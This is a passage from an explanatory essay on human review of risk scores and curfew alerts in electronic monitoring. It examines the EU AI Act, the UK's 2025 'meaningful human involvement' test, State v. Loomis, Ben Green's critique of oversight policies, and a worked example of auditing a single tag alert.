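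Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties between provider and deployer does not match what psychologists know about automation bias. Only the provider has a duty to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where workload, motivation and the organisation of work contribute to it along with the design of the screen. For example, the provider of a risk score can add a warning under the number but cannot reduce a probation officer's caseload.

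They also doubt that the duty is easy to enforce. Proving that automation bias affected a decision requires knowing what the right decision was, and in many cases nobody knows. This makes the duty harder to enforce for risk scores than for alerts, which staff can often check.

Another weakness of warnings about automation bias is that they do not help reviewers identify which outputs are wrong. A reviewer who knows that most alerts are false still has to work out whether the next one is. Without better evidence, reviewers who heed the warning may reject more alerts, including real ones.

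Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date for law enforcement and certain other uses is 2 December 2027.

A system already in use when the rules take effect in December 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. VioGén would be 23 years old by then. Agencies therefore have a reason to finish a significant redesign shortly before December 2027, because finishing it a month later would make the duties apply more than two and a half years earlier.

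### Whether a curfew rule is an AI system

Software that follows a single curfew rule, raising an alert if the tag is out of range of the home beacon after 19:00, is almost certainly not an AI system under the AI Act. The Act applies only to a system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and this software infers nothing because it follows a rule that a person set in advance. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out operations under rules written by people, and guidance that the Commission issued in 2025 also excludes basic data processing that follows fixed instructions.

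Other software used in monitoring is harder to classify, and one tag may depend on several kinds.

| Software | Is it likely to be an AI system? |
|---|---|
| Alert when the tag is out of range after 19:00 | No, because a person wrote the whole rule |
| Risk score that adds fixed points for past convictions | Doubtful, although researchers may have derived the points from data |
| OxRec, with weights from a Cox regression | Disputed |
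| Comparison of the wearer's face with an enrolment photo | Yes, if the software learned from examples, as modern face recognition does |
| Ranking of alerts that a model learned from past cases | Yes |

The dispute over OxRec arises because its weights come from data, which suggests inference, while the Commission's guidance places some uses of well-established methods such as linear and logistic regression outside the definition. The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Software that combines many human-written rules to reach a conclusion of its own could still be covered, because the 2026 amendments list "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI.

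This boundary makes sense for a law about AI, but it has little to do with how much harm an alert can cause. The lost signal that led police to jail Cody McCormick in Wisconsin would probably fall outside the Act even if it had happened in Spain. The Law Enforcement Directive is more useful because Article 11 refers to automated processing and does not require AI. If a Spanish agency jailed people whenever a signal remained lost, without considering anything else, a defence lawyer would have a good argument that the decision was automated.

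The Council of Europe's position is less clear. Its definition of AI also depends on inference, and it defines "related digital technologies" as devices and systems whose data AI uses. A strict reading excludes a plain curfew rule, but the recommendation explicitly refers to automatic alerts, which suggests that it was meant to cover alerts from such rules.

### Meaningful involvement in British law

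British courts can consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, and the AI Act does not govern what British agencies do at home. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead tries to define the human role. It treats a law enforcement decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

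This test deals with the two-second signature better than the word "solely" does on its own, because an official who signs whatever appears on the screen is present but hardly involved. However, the Act does not specify how much involvement is enough. It sets no minimum review time, does not list the evidence the official must see, and does not require the official to disagree with the software occasionally. Ministers can make regulations on which arrangements count as meaningful, so they could tighten the test or declare a fairly cursory review sufficient.

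The Act also makes automated decisions easier to use. The previous law prohibited significant decisions that were solely automated unless another law required or authorised them. The Act keeps a similar restriction for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other such decisions, the agency must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The agency can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

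The definition therefore matters more than it did, because an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has to claim that its staff were meaningfully involved. For a breach pack in England and Wales, that claim seems fair if a probation officer reads the pack, phones the wearer and can decide to take no action. It is weaker for a Home Office official who accepts the review tool's recommendation to keep someone on a tag without opening the medical report. (Immigration work generally comes under Britain's ordinary data protection rules, but the 2025 Act put the same definition into those.)

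### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is a Wisconsin decision based on the constitutional right to a fair process. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

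Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It pointed out that he could check the answers entered about him, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the determining factor in deciding whether the person can live safely in the community. Judges may consider it when setting the conditions of supervision and the responses to violations, the decisions most relevant to tagging. Reports containing a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, for instance that the company does not disclose how it weights the answers, that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population,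 and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

Being able to check the answers would not have helped a Dutch prisoner whose answers were correct but whose score was calculated by software using the wrong formula. Similarly, a warning may make a judge cautious about all scores, but it does not show which ones are wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

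*Loomis* and *SCHUFA* also apply different tests for a score's influence. The Wisconsin court looked at whether the judge had given independent reasons, while the European court looked at how strongly the decision depended on the score in practice. The European test is harder to satisfy with words alone, since anyone can list other reasons after seeing a score. But it is also harder to apply to a single defendant, because measuring how far a score affects decisions requires many cases.

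### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies assign to them, and that the promise of checking makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should have rejected. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who failed to intervene.

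A hypothetical example shows how a safeguard could do harm in this way. An agency is considering software that will wrongly report 1,000 people a year as absent. The agency is willing to accept 100 wrongful arrests a year, and it approves the software because it expects staff to catch 90% of the errors.

| | Errors caught | Wrongful arrests a year |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency expects | 900 | 100 |
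| What happens if staff catch 30% | 300 | 700 |
| What happens if the agency rejects the software | None to catch | 0 |

Review still helps once the software is in use, because it prevents 300 wrongful arrests. But without the expectation of review, the agency would not have bought the software. (The last row is too favourable to Green, since whatever the agency used instead would cause mistakes of its own, and might miss more real breaches.)

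Green proposes instead moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it publicly and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. In the example, the agency would have to measure the 30% before anyone went to jail.

The experimental evidence for Green's first point is stronger for scores than for alerts. Dutch officers had almost no way to find the errors in OxRec's code, but an ordinary employee can often find out that a curfew alert is false. When employees can't, it is usually because they lack time, information or authority, all of which an agency can supply. Green's second point also applies to alerts, because an agency that has promised human review may never find out whether its staff have the time, information and authority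 to do it.

### Making review work

People who think human review can work do not usually claim that putting a person in front of a screen is enough. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, told a privacy professionals' association that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" (IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*). He objects to relying on review without thinking about how it will work.

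Some proposals concern the design of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition by Sterz and colleagues, under which overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, have control over their own actions and are motivated to do the job properly. A tired employee can lack that self-control even with excellent software and full authority.

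Faas and colleagues then ran workshops with four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists, who checked how an AI system had graded student tests. Each person had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they concentrated on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the system tended to grade badly.

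A monitoring centre could similarly give staff more time for alerts from places with poor reception or from tags with a history of faults. But grading is much easier than judging an alert, because the participants had a sample solution beside them. The workshops also ended with paper designs for a better screen, which do not show that staff would catch more errors.

Another proposal is to train staff. EuroPris' *The Implementation of the Council of Europe Recommendations*, a summary of a webinar for prison services, suggests starting with their general understanding of AI. This would have had limited value in the Dutch case, where officers needed to know specifically that OxRec ignored severe mental illness. The 2026 amendments also softened the EU's own training duty. Organisations must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy among staff, but they do not have to guarantee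 that any individual reaches a particular level.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers would have to follow the evidence and not just add a warning. This would help most if the standards also required tests under realistic conditions. A monitoring centre could adapt the planted-error test suggested earlier for VioGén by mixing alerts it knows to be real or false into a normal shift. It would need to intercept these alerts before anyone acted on them.

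This reply requires the institution to prove that review works, which is a good deal of what Green argues for. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is poor. Green would stop the agency from using the system until it has the evidence, whereas the AI Act mostly allows the agency to go ahead if it has assigned suitable people and designed the system so that they can intervene.

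### Questions about one alert

In an invented case, a man has a curfew from 19:00. His tag, its battery nearly full, loses contact at 18:58, as it has on 11 earlier evenings at the same address. At 19:04 the software reports him absent. An employee at the monitoring centre forwards the alert at 19:06, and the next afternoon an officer asks a court for a warrant. The AI Act probably doesn't cover this alert, but a reviewer can still use its standards as a checklist, together with the British test and the Council of Europe's rules.

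| Question | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Who saw the alert? | The employee and the officer, with their roles and training |
| What evidence did they have? | The last reading, the battery level, the 11 earlier gaps, the court's order and the man's own account |
| How long did they spend on it? | When each of them opened and closed it, what they did in between, and how many other alerts were waiting |
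| What could they do about it? | Whether each of them could close it, delay it or ask for a visit, and whose approval they needed |

The evidence matters most in this case. An officer who receives only the software's message that the man is absent has no reason to doubt it. The 11 earlier gaps make an innocent explanation much more likely. If the centre's screen shows those gaps but its report to the officer leaves them out, the officer has the power to stop the warrant but doesn't know the best reason to do so.

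The employee's two minutes on the alert may have been enough to read the history, but probably not to telephone the man and wait for an answer. If a proper check takes six minutes and alerts arrive at 30 an hour, the centre needs three people on duty to check them all, and one person can check only a third. Recorded times are more useful for ruling out a review than for proving one. Nobody can read a tag's history in four seconds, but someone who keeps an alert open for ten minutes may not be reading it.

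The employee's authority can also make it easier to forward an alert than to close it. If forwarding takes one click but closing needs a supervisor's approval, forwarding will usually be the sensible choice at the end of a long shift. Requiring the same short written reason for both is a simple remedy. The officer should be able to ask for a visit before asking for a warrant, and the court should receive the tag's history along with the allegation.

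The man also needs this record, because he can't contest an alleged absence effectively without knowing that his tag lost contact two minutes before his curfew began. Two of the Council of Europe's aims can conflict here, because it also wants services to keep identifiable data no longer than strictly necessary, which protects the privacy of people on tags. If the centre deletes each closed alert after a month, the records of most of the 11 earlier gaps could be gone before his lawyer asks for them.
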